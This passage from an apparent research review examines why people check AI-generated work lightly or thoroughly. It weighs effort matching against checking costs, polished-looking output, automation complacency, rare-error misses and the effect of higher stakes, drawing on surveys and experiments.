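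Duxbury and colleagues also ran a version in which students spent time to save time. Of their tests, this is the closest to weighing a check against a draft, and it showed no relative thinking either. They suggest that the trade-off was so clear that people didn't need a comparison. The trade-off in checking is less clear, because a check prevents a possible loss rather than saving a number of minutes, so relative thinking might still appear there.

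An earlier experiment by Leclerc, Schmitt and Dubé did find relative thinking about time. Duxbury and colleagues think this was because its wording didn't say when the two journeys would take place, so people could treat them as separate events. People usually check a draft soon after it is produced, so the negative result would be the better guide. *Spending time vs money* (2012) notes that it is harder to say what else 20 minutes could be used for than what else $5 could buy. That uncertainty might lead people to judge checking time against production time, but the train experiments show no sign of it.

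Even a consultant who thinks in relative terms may compare the time a check takes with the time the AI saved her, rather than with the AI's 20 seconds. On the GDPval tasks, a review took about 24 times as long as GPT-5's draft, but only about a quarter as long as doing the task by hand. Relative thinking therefore predicts light checking only if people compare the check with the AI's time, and the evidence that they do is an analogy with shopping.

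### When the AI has done the creative part

People might also put less effort into a task because their own part no longer seems to matter. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA, reason that people who evaluate AI output may feel that their role has been reduced to approving it. But they might equally feel that human judgement matters more when a machine did the earlier work. The economists ran the same experiment in nationally representative surveys of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to see which effect was stronger.

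Participants read that many people drink too little water, then rated how meaningful it would be to evaluate slogans for a campaign about the problem. They then rated three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half the participants read that AI marketing software had written them and half that a marketing professional had. Afterwards, participants rated the task's meaning again and how much they trusted the author to write good slogans. Finally, they could offer a slogan of their own, which Nikolova and colleagues used as their measure of effort.

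| Effect of the AI label | United States | Netherlands | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task meaning (7-point scale) | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.09 |
| Share offering their own slogan | −0.5 points (not significant) | −4.4 points | −3.4 points |
| Trust in the author's creative ability (5-point scale) | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Rated creativity of the slogans (5-point scale) | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.09 |

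The fall in meaning was very small, at 0.07 standard deviations. The effect on effort was larger. About 26% of all participants offered a slogan, so a drop of 3.4 percentage points is a relative fall of 13%. Most of the drop came from the Dutch sample, although the difference between the two countries was not statistically significant. The design can't show why people contributed less. They may have felt replaceable, felt less ownership of the task or seen less room to express themselves.

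Another experiment suggests the opposite. Abel and Johnson (2025), whose work Nikolova and colleagues discuss, had 654 people read the same AI-written story, labelled as written by either a human or ChatGPT. The label made no difference to how long they spent reading. Among those who went on to do a typing task to read the ending, people who had seen the AI label typed about 19% more words. This result covers only people who chose to continue, so it is hard to compare with one from a full sample.

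Offering a slogan is also different from checking one. Checking a slogan means comparing it with something else, for example by looking up whether its health claim is true. The survey asked people to add an idea, which a careful checker doesn't need to do. The consultant can look up every figure in her memo or rewrite its introduction, and neither task requires the other.

The AI label also lowered trust in the author, and people who expect worse work have a reason to check it for longer. Participants had nothing to check in this experiment, but if they had, they might have checked more even while contributing less. The experiment also varied who had made the slogans, and it didn't state how long they took to make. It supports the general idea that people hold back effort when AI has done the creative work, but it applies to effort matching only by analogy.

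Correcting AI output is closer to checking than inventing slogans is. Nikolova and colleagues describe three experiments by Zhang and Amos (2026), in which people judged creative work to be less meaningful when it involved prompting an AI or correcting its output than when a human did all of it. They also saw less autonomy in such work and less chance to use their skills. However, they were judging imaginary jobs, so the experiments don't show that anyone would correct the output less carefully.

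In *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary for the think tank Brookings, the same economists advise employers to make individual contributions visible and give workers real responsibility for the final output. That advice would improve checking if people take more care over work that feels like their own.

### Feeling answerable for the text

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", whatever its legal status. Writers tend to feel this less when AI does more of the writing. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people who wrote less felt less ownership of the final text. Paragraph-long AI suggestions could improve the writing but weakened the feeling further.

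People can feel little ownership of a text without considering the AI its author. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes a study in which an AI wrote postcards for people. When it wrote the entire message, they felt little ownership of it but did not name the AI as the author. The consultant could likewise sign the memo while feeling that it isn't quite hers.

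People seem to regain some sense of ownership when they do a little of the work. The same paper reports that people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories, and that people felt more ownership when they inserted AI suggestions by hand than when software inserted them. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites a similar finding by Wasi and colleagues, whose participants felt more in control and more accountable when they edited the suggestions or chose among them.

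In all these cases, the effort that matters is the user's own. A consultant who spends an hour on a detailed prompt and gets the memo in 20 seconds should feel more ownership than one who types one line and waits an hour. If ownership affects checking, people would match their checking to their own work, however long the AI took.

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), which studies how creators feel about their own AI-assisted work, raises the possibility that people value a thing less when it took them less effort. If so, AI itself may not be the cause of the weaker attachment, and someone who copied a paragraph from an old template might feel much the same about it as someone who had an AI write it.

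These studies measured feelings about a text, and it is uncertain how those feelings affect checking. If the consultant felt answerable for only half of a $1,000 loss, she would stop checking after about 13 minutes instead of 20. But writers may be reluctant to look for faults in a text they are attached to, and may read one more suspiciously if they regard it as somebody else's. Weaker ownership could therefore lead to more checking or to less. It also doesn't reduce what the consultant owes the client if the tax rule is wrong.

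### What recipients withhold

A user who prompts an AI herself doesn't owe it any effort in return, so reciprocity can affect checking only when someone passes AI work on to another person. The recipient may resent spending 20 minutes on something that took the sender almost no time.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with experience of code review how the effort behind a submission affected their own. Of 128 usable answers, 57% linked the reviewer's effort to visible effort by the contributor. These reviewers said they were more willing to spend time, explain their reasoning and teach when they could see that the contributor had worked hard.

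When AI code showed little human work, however, reviewers mainly withheld teaching. In 45% of the answers, they described a narrower, more suspicious kind of review, and one called such a submission "a document to audit rather than a collaboration to participate in". Elsewhere in the survey, reviewers commonly reported demanding more proof that AI code worked. By their own account, then, they gave the sender less help but examined the code no less closely, whereas effort matching predicts that they would examine it less closely.

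These answers describe behaviour that the study did not observe. Rahman and colleagues also applied the idea of reciprocal exchange only after seeing the answers, and they call for experiments that directly vary the signs of effort.

Office workers also report extra work when colleagues send them careless AI output, known as "workslop". The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 US desk workers in September 2025. Some 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. Among those who used AI at work, 18% admitted sending content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* that the effort a sender saves can become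 work for the recipient.

But people can report only the workslop they recognise. If a colleague glanced at the consultant's memo and used it without noticing the wrong tax rule, the incident would not appear in the survey. The two hours therefore measure how much work recipients do after they spot a problem, and are only weak evidence of how hard they look for one.

Recipients also need to know, or at least suspect, that the work took little effort. Choudhuri and colleagues note that senders don't always disclose their use of AI, and that disclosure can make others trust them less. Even when recipients know AI was involved, it is uncertain how this affects their behaviour. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labelled as AI-assisted than from the same message without the label.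 It leaves open whether they would respond to the sender differently.

### What else comes with speed

Suppose a firm found that its staff spent two minutes checking each AI memo and 20 minutes checking each colleague's report. The staff might be matching their checking to the effort that went into each document, but the gap could also have other causes. Fast AI output tends to be polished, plentiful and laborious to check, and each of these could reduce checking even among people who ignore how long the work took to produce.

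Together, these changes could eliminate checking. If polished prose leads the consultant to halve her estimate of the error rate, she will check the $1,000 memo for 13 minutes instead of 20. If missing sources also make errors twice as hard to find, she will check for slightly less time still. If a queue of other drafts then doubles the value of her time, her best choice, by her own estimates, will be to send the memo unchecked. If the error rate is in fact still 10%, her estimate of it is wrong, but the other two changes are sound reasons to check less.

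In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78% of reviewers said they had more submissions to review since AI-written ones became common. A comparison of fast and slow work should adjust for this larger queue, but the two would still differ in polish and in how much effort they take to check, which workplace records rarely capture.

An experiment that changed only how long people were told the work took would avoid the problem, and much of what it needs already exists. Tan and colleagues have published their software for delaying a chatbot's replies. To measure checking, an experimenter could log clicks and searches and ask people which sources they used, as Villavicencio and colleagues did. Nobody seems to have combined the two methods.

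The closest existing result gives little support to the idea that people match their effort to the work that went in. When Tan and colleagues asked participants how hard they had worked, the average answers were between 64 and 67 out of 100, with no significant difference between waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds. But these participants were writing slogans and advice, so their effort may not have gone into checking. The shortest and longest waits were also only 18 seconds apart, far less than the gap between 20 seconds and two days. To test a gap that large, an experimenter would have to tell people how long the work took, and they would have to believe it.

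## How checking costs and finished-looking output discourage checking

The consultant might skip the check even if she didn't know how long the AI took, because checking is tedious, the memo looks finished, and the last dozen memos were fine. Researchers have tested these influences more directly than effort matching, although they have often measured reliance rather than checking.

### Checking a maze

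In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people who accept a wrong AI answer are often making a strategic choice. They weigh the effort of engaging with the problem against what a right answer is worth to them, and accept the AI's answer when the effort doesn't seem worthwhile. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online.

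Participants saw mazes with four exits and had to pick the correct one. A simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze and was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies got 83.5% right, so participants had no obvious reason to defer to the AI or to ignore it. They didn't know its accuracy, and they got feedback on their answers only during training. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted, which would be 25% if they guessed at random.

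The mazes ranged from 10-by-10 to 50-by-50 grids. Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw its path to that exit, either drawn on the maze or written as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. One study also offered the same people 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

| What changed | Overreliance |
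|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, no path shown | Rose |
| Path drawn on an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Path drawn on a hard maze | Fell |
| Path drawn instead of written out, medium or hard maze | Fell |
| Drawn path turned blue after crossing a wall, hard maze | Fell to zero |
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct hard maze | Fell |

A drawn path saves little work on a small maze, which people can solve almost as quickly by themselves. On a large maze, following a line is much easier than searching for a route. The written moves took more work to follow and did no better than a suggestion alone. Only 15 people saw the version with the blue line, so its perfect result is promising but tentative.

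The last study measured how much pay its 76 participants would give up to save effort. They repeatedly chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller sum for one that also showed the path. The smaller sum rose or fell after each choice until it matched what the path was worth to them. They gave up about 17 more credits on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one. The amounts were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

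These studies recorded which answers people accepted, so they can't show directly who checked. Some participants may have tried to solve a harder maze and failed. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six of their test solvers got it right, and a harder maze only if at least one got it wrong. But inability can't explain every wrong answer people accepted, because the same people accepted fewer wrong answers to hard mazes when a correct answer earned them more than a cent.

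Vasconcelos and colleagues never varied how long the AI seemed to take, so they did not test effort matching. Their results do make it less necessary as an explanation, because people can accept wrong answers simply to save themselves work. It is uncertain whether this carries over to a client memo, because the task had low stakes and a single right answer, and some participants enjoyed it.

### Sources and explanations

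The drawn path helped because people could compare it with the maze, which the AI did not make. A line through a wall is wrong however confidently the AI recommends it. A source can give the reader of a memo a similar check. If the consultant can click on the tax rule and read the official text, she may find out in a minute whether it is still in force. If the AI instead adds a paragraph on why the rule applies, she has more to read and nothing new to check the memo against. The paragraph may still satisfy her, because it answers the question that would have made her look at the source.

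*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that people accepted more answers and detected errors less well when an AI had written the supporting text than when they saw source passages. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations made people faster but did not reduce errors from over-relying on the system, and sometimes increased them.

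An explanation probably helps with hard problems only if people can check it without solving the problem themselves. Someone who could never solve a large maze can still see a line cross a wall. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations reduced overreliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones, which seems to contradict the maze result. But they used feature-based explanations, which list the pieces of information that most influenced the AI's answer, and people can't judge such a list unless they already have some idea of the right answer.

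Making AI work easier to check may not help people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of how people review the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It reports that people missed small but important errors in long records of what the agent had done. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

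### A job with no clear end

Checking is also hard to finish. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, cognitive engineer Karen Feigh (2026) uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy that people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. She notes that writers usually know when their work is done, or at least good enough. Someone checking a memo doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so they have to decide what to examine and when to stop.

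Some checks have a clear end. The consultant can tick off each figure in the memo as she looks it up. But if the memo omits a tax exemption it should mention, nothing on the page shows her that it's missing.

Her checking also usually has no visible result. If one memo in ten has a serious error, as assumed earlier, a 20-minute check finds an error in about one memo in 12 and leaves the other 11 unchanged. Even a memo that passes has a 1.5% chance of containing an error she missed. Feigh argues that people find checking hard to keep up because, unlike writing, it often produces no visible progress.

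Finding an error makes the job longer, because the checker then has to correct it and check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had identified when the fix took more work. The prospect of that work may also discourage people from looking for mistakes, although the research concerned mistakes they had already found.

### Output that looks finished

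People may also skip a check because nothing about the output suggests that it needs one. The largest set of observations comes from *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic sampled 9,830 conversations with several exchanges from one week in January 2026, and used AI classifiers to record whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

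| What users did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Noted missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

Users gave Claude more direction but questioned the result less. This is surprising because, across the whole sample, users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they refined the work, and four times as likely to note missing context.

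Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished when it looks finished, but it also offers less worrying explanations. People may ask for artifacts in tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing a screen layout rather than analysing a legal question. Or they may check outside the chat, by running the code, trying out the app or showing the draft to a colleague. The classifiers covered only what users typed, so they would have missed it if the consultant had opened the tax code in another window. Users who ask Claude to explain itself are showing skepticism, but asking doesn't verify the work.

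The pattern doesn't fit effort matching well. Claude usually takes longer to produce a document or a program than a short reply, so people who matched their checking to production time should question artifacts more. But this is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the tasks differed in many ways and users may see both kinds of output as almost instant.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives more direct evidence that appearance affects judgement. Its participants relied heavily on length, formality and number of citations when they evaluated AI answers. Feigh adds that people tend to find text more credible when it is easy to read. None of these features shows that a statement is true. Six references at the foot of a memo might reassure the consultant even if she opens none of them.

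In programming, passing tests can discourage further checking, just as polished prose can. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent defect", an error that the study's automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes where they caught it, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

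### An AI that is usually right

People can also stop checking because earlier outputs were fine. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it harms performance.

In one experiment, 40 people operated a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied.

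When monitoring was the only task, however, people noticed failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having another task. The consultant with other clients waiting resembles the participants who also had to steer. She may be less alert partly because her attention is worth more elsewhere, which would link complacency to checking costs.

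Dissanayake and colleagues heard something similar when they interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before their experiment. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on the result. Another began checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The experiment suggests that such a jolt wears off quickly. After a task in which the agent's code visibly failed the automatic checks, participants fixed a silent defect in the next task in 12 of 24 cases, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference held after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but those 11 cases came from just six people. Across all task orders, an earlier visible failure made no difference to how many silent defects people caught.

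*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025), a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, also found more checking among people who had met problems such as unreliable or locally irrelevant answers. Of these people, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the rest. But people who check more also find more faults, so the survey can't show whether the problems or the checking came first.

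### Why people miss rare errors

Complacent people look less, but even people who are looking miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for a target, such as a weapon in a baggage scan or an abnormality in a medical image. Each comparison was between searches in which about half the images contained a target and searches in which far fewer did, usually 2% to 5%.

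When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not reliably change. In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

People can miss most of the items they are looking for when those items are very rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

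In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. People who miss such targets may therefore not be choosing to save effort. A consultant could likewise open every source, intending to check it, and still miss the one figure that doesn't match.

A second reader may not solve the problem, since both readers can share the tendency to miss rare targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items contained one, and pooling more people's judgements did not reduce the misses.

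These findings apply to checking a memo only by analogy, because spotting a wrong tax rule is different from spotting a shape hidden in a picture. Feedback differs too. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. The consultant rarely finds out so soon, so rare errors may affect her less than they affect people in a laboratory.

### Whether lighter checking is reasonable

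If AI models make fewer errors, people should check their output less. By the earlier formula, a tenfold drop in the error rate cuts the best amount of time to spend checking a memo with $10,000 at stake from 43 minutes to 20. A drop in checking is therefore evidence of complacency only if it is larger than the drop in errors justifies.

But this calculation assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to find as the old ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on supervising AI in areas where errors have serious consequences, argues that they will be harder to find, because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Suppose that errors become ten times rarer but take an average of 20 minutes to find instead of ten. The best length for a check is then about 26 minutes, and the chance that an error remains is 0.27%, twice what it was with the worse AI. The consultant is still slightly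 better off because she saves 17 minutes of checking. But if she doesn't realize that errors now take longer to find and stops after 20 minutes, the chance rises to 0.37%.

When errors are rare, it makes sense to be somewhat less suspicious of an odd-looking figure, but with $10,000 at stake she should still look it up, even though it is probably right.

Employers may also have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate, according to an analysis by Bastani and Cachon cited in *Flow-by-Flow*.

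It matters how the consultant learned that the AI had improved. If she sends most memos unchecked and hears no complaints, she may count them all as successes, including any with unnoticed errors. Her confidence is a poor guide, since the participants who missed silent defects usually felt sure of their work too. Thoroughly checking a random sample of memos would give her a better estimate of the AI's reliability, and she would need to repeat this whenever the model or the type of memo changed.

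### Separating these explanations from effort matching

The clearest tests hold the stated production time constant and change something else about the memo or the situation.

| What changes | If people match checking to effort | If the other explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain or professional formatting | No change, or more checking if polish looks like extra work | Less checking of the professional-looking memo |
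| A long run of correct memos or a recent visible mistake | No change | Less checking after the correct run |
| Other urgent work or none | No change | Less checking when other work is waiting |

Varying the formatting is an especially useful way to test the explanations because they can predict opposite results. A long memo with many citations may discourage checking because it looks reassuring, or encourage it because a lot of work seems to have gone into it. An experimenter would need to record whether people opened the sources and ask how much effort they thought the memo had taken.

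Such records would also show whether people decided not to check or had a lapse of attention. Effort matching predicts that people open fewer sources for quick work. If they open just as many but catch fewer errors, mind wandering or a readiness to see nothing wrong is a better explanation.

The opposite test, proposed earlier, changes only the stated production time. If people still checked the 20-second version less, its appearance and the AI's track record couldn't explain the difference. If the check were also almost instant, the effort of checking couldn't explain it either.

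Researchers could test effort matching against complacency by using a slow AI with an excellent record. Suppose an agent spends three hours on every memo and its last 50 were all correct. People who match their checking to the AI's effort would still read its memos closely, while complacent people would have stopped long before the fiftieth.

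## Whether people check more when more is at stake

By the formula given earlier, the consultant should check a memo for about 20 minutes when an undetected error would cost $1,000, and for about 43 minutes when it would cost $10,000. Many people say they check more when more is at stake. Experiments suggest that higher stakes make people try harder, but trying harder doesn't always help them find errors. Most of the experiments didn't record whether anyone checked.

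### What users say

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and its hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that such systems produce. Among those who used such systems, 38% said they always verify the information they get, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. A quarter said it depends on what could happen if the answer were wrong. One respondent checked information again "if it really has to be correct", as for a university essay. Others didn't check simple facts or things that didn't matter to them personally.

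One respondent described a rule close to the formula. They were more likely to verify an answer if an error would do more damage, if the answer seemed illogical, or if they knew too little to judge it themselves. The damage corresponds to the stakes, and an illogical answer is a sign of a likely error.

The respondent with the university essay reported trusting the information completely when a mistake would be harmless, but only 70–80% when it had to be right. This probably describes how much doubt the respondent was willing to ignore, since the purpose of an answer doesn't change the chance that it is wrong. Survey answers about trust can therefore reflect decisions about checking, and vice versa.

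Blind people who use AI to read labels also have to decide whether to check its answers, but often can't do so by looking at the label. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 blind people for ten days as they used Be My AI, an app that describes photographs. Several were happy to trust it about food, clothes or road signs, but for medication labels and medical reports they preferred to ask a sighted person or compare answers from several AI tools.

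Some of these precautions are better checks than others. A sighted person who reads the label provides an independent answer, but a second AI tool may misread the same blurred photograph. When identifying medicines, some participants skipped the app and asked a sighted person instead, which avoids the risk without checking any AI output.

The effort of checking mattered to them too. A few participants accepted wrong descriptions of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, whose complicated layouts made the answers hard to verify. Another participant noticed a wrong expiry date on a bag of salad, but only because she knew the salad couldn't be that old. These accounts suggest that people weigh the stakes against the effort of checking, as they should according to the formula. But the accounts come from only 11 people, and about 93% of the interactions those people logged took place during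 leisure activities, so the study contains few cases where much was at stake.

### Checking as a habit

Some people may check without weighing the stakes. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that frequent users verify AI output out of habit, much as careful writers proofread. Of 153 people surveyed, most of them young and studying technical subjects, 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. Answers to this question were almost unrelated to how much people trusted chatbots in general (correlation 0.01). One participant usually trusted the chatbot's responses but wrote, "i always check the response".

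According to the formula, people who trust a chatbot more should check it less if the stakes are the same. But they may also use it for more important work, and the higher stakes could cancel out the effect of trust. Pyae measured trust and verification with one question each, which makes a weak relationship hard to detect. Excluding five people who gave the same answer to every question moved the correlation to −0.12, which is still too small to distinguish from zero in a survey of this size. The result makes a strong link between trust and checking unlikely, but it doesn't show that checking is a habit.

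Pyae also asked which kinds of output people always verify. 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output and 37% creative ideas. The difference in stakes could explain this, since a wrong fact usually does more harm than a dull idea. However, facts are also easier to look up, and people may expect more errors in them. It is also unclear what verifying a creative idea would involve, so some respondents may have meant rereading it or considering whether they liked it.

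### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Surveys give very different figures for how often people check. In the study by Kelley and colleagues described earlier, only 13% of respondents said they always did, about a third of the share that Ryser and colleagues found. A global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Ryser and colleagues cite, found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. The surveys covered different people and asked different questions, but their results differ too much to treat any single figure as a measure of behaviour.

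Individual answers can be inconsistent too. Some people who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify also admitted to relying uncritically on AI summaries. The survey showed respondents a hallucination, and a few wrote that it had shaken their trust. In later answers, they may have described themselves as more careful than they are.

People find it even harder to report their reasons accurately than their habits. Stakes are a respectable reason for checking or not checking, so people may cite them even when something else drove the decision. If the consultant skipped a check because it was tedious, she might later sincerely say that she skipped it because the memo wasn't important.

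People also have to notice the stakes before they can respond to them. The consultant might send an internal note unchecked because she thinks little depends on it, without realising that a colleague will copy its tax rule into a client's filing. She could still truthfully say that she checks all the work she believes is important.

### Payment, feedback and wrong answers

Researchers can avoid these problems by changing the stakes in an experiment and observing what people do. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

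Participants answered seven questions, and most could open a chat with ChatGPT beside each one. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Study 1 tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those with access opened the chat on a little over half of the questions, and when they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. On questions where the chatbot was faulty, people with access got 31.5% right, compared with 45.8% for people without a chatbot.

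Study 3 tested whether people would do better with more reason to be accurate. Of its 450 online participants, about half earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. The control group got no bonus or feedback.

| Result | Control group | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
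| Followed the chatbot's right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Answered correctly without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The override rate for wrong answers more than doubled, but Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the stakes. In the formula, payment raises the loss from an error, while feedback raises the user's estimate of how often errors occur, because someone who follows the chatbot then sees when its answer was wrong. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so participants could learn quickly that it makes mistakes, and feedback alone might have produced most of the effect.

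Participants also followed more of the chatbot's right answers, so suspicion can't be the whole explanation. Suspicion alone would have led them to reject more right answers as well as wrong ones. They became better at telling the two apart, probably because they worked out more of the problems themselves. The large improvement on the question without the chatbot supports this.

Still, override rates don't directly measure checking. A participant could reject an answer on a hunch without checking it. Another could work through the problem, make the same tempting mistake as the chatbot, and accept its answer. The rates also cover only questions on which people chose to open the chat, and the bonus may have changed when they opened it.

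An experiment with four groups, given payment alone, feedback alone, both or neither, could separate the effects of payment and feedback. The nearest evidence for payment alone is the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a higher payment reduced overreliance on AI in hard mazes without feedback during the task. That study also suggests that stakes have a real effect, although the sums were small in both studies. Apart from the lottery, nobody in Study 3 could earn more than $1.40 in bonuses. Even with the bonus and feedback, people followed 58% of the wrong answers.

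A time limit made less difference than the bonus and feedback did. In Study 2, half the participants had only 30 seconds for each question, which should have made it harder to check the chatbot. They followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those without a limit. Many people in both groups may have accepted the answers too quickly for the limit to matter.

### Trying harder and reasoning better

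Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether much larger sums have more effect, though without AI. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions that people often get wrong and offered some a bonus of about $1.30 and others about $130, which was more than the students' median monthly income.

Besides the Cognitive Reflection Test, the students did three types of task. In the first, they used a medical test result to judge how likely a patient was to have cancer, or solved a similar problem about car accidents. People often get these problems wrong by ignoring how rare the condition is. In the second, the students chose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule was true. These first two types each had an abstract version and a more familiar one. In the third, the students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, which tends to pull people's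 estimates towards it.

| Task | Extra time with the larger bonus | Change in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 56 seconds | +10 |
| Probability problem, abstract | 142 seconds | −3 (not significant) |
| Probability problem, familiar | 191 seconds | +8 (not significant) |
| Card problem, abstract | 52 seconds | −5 (not significant) |
| Card problem, familiar | 29 seconds | +3 (not significant) |
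| Estimates after an irrelevant number | 24 seconds | No significant change in bias |

With the larger bonus, students spent 39% longer on the questions on average. But their accuracy clearly improved only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where people can easily see that the tempting answer is wrong if they stop to examine it. Enke and colleagues conclude that other problems require the right way of looking at them, which people don't find through effort alone.

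Shaw and Nave used the same test, so their results may overstate how much stakes would help with harder material. A study that measured only accuracy could understate the effect of stakes, because on the probability problems it would have missed a large increase in effort.

Both kinds of problem appear in the consultant's memo. If she would normally assume that the tax rule is still in force, higher stakes may be enough to make her look it up. If she has misunderstood how the rule applies, she could spend another hour on the memo and reach the same wrong conclusion. But unlike the students in Nairobi, who had to rely on their own reasoning, she can ask a tax specialist, and high stakes might help her most by persuading her to do so.

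The students also seem to have stopped too soon. None used the full 100 minutes allowed, yet across the tasks, those who spent an extra minute on a problem were about one percentage point more likely to get it right. The larger bonus depended on one of two questions, chosen at random, so an extra minute on either was worth about 65 cents, or $39 an hour. At that rate, three hours would have earned them roughly a month's income.

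This calculation is valid only if the extra minute caused the improvement, but the data show only a correlation. The students may also have found the work unpleasant or doubted that it would help. But many were confident. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, their average confidence rating was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although they got most of the answers wrong.

Overconfidence can cancel out the effect of stakes, because higher stakes lead people to check more only if they have some doubt. If the consultant is certain that the memo is right, she has no reason to check it, even with $10,000 at stake.

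### Having to answer for the result

People may also check more carefully if they expect to explain their performance to someone. Psychologists have studied this kind of accountability as a remedy for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for other information.

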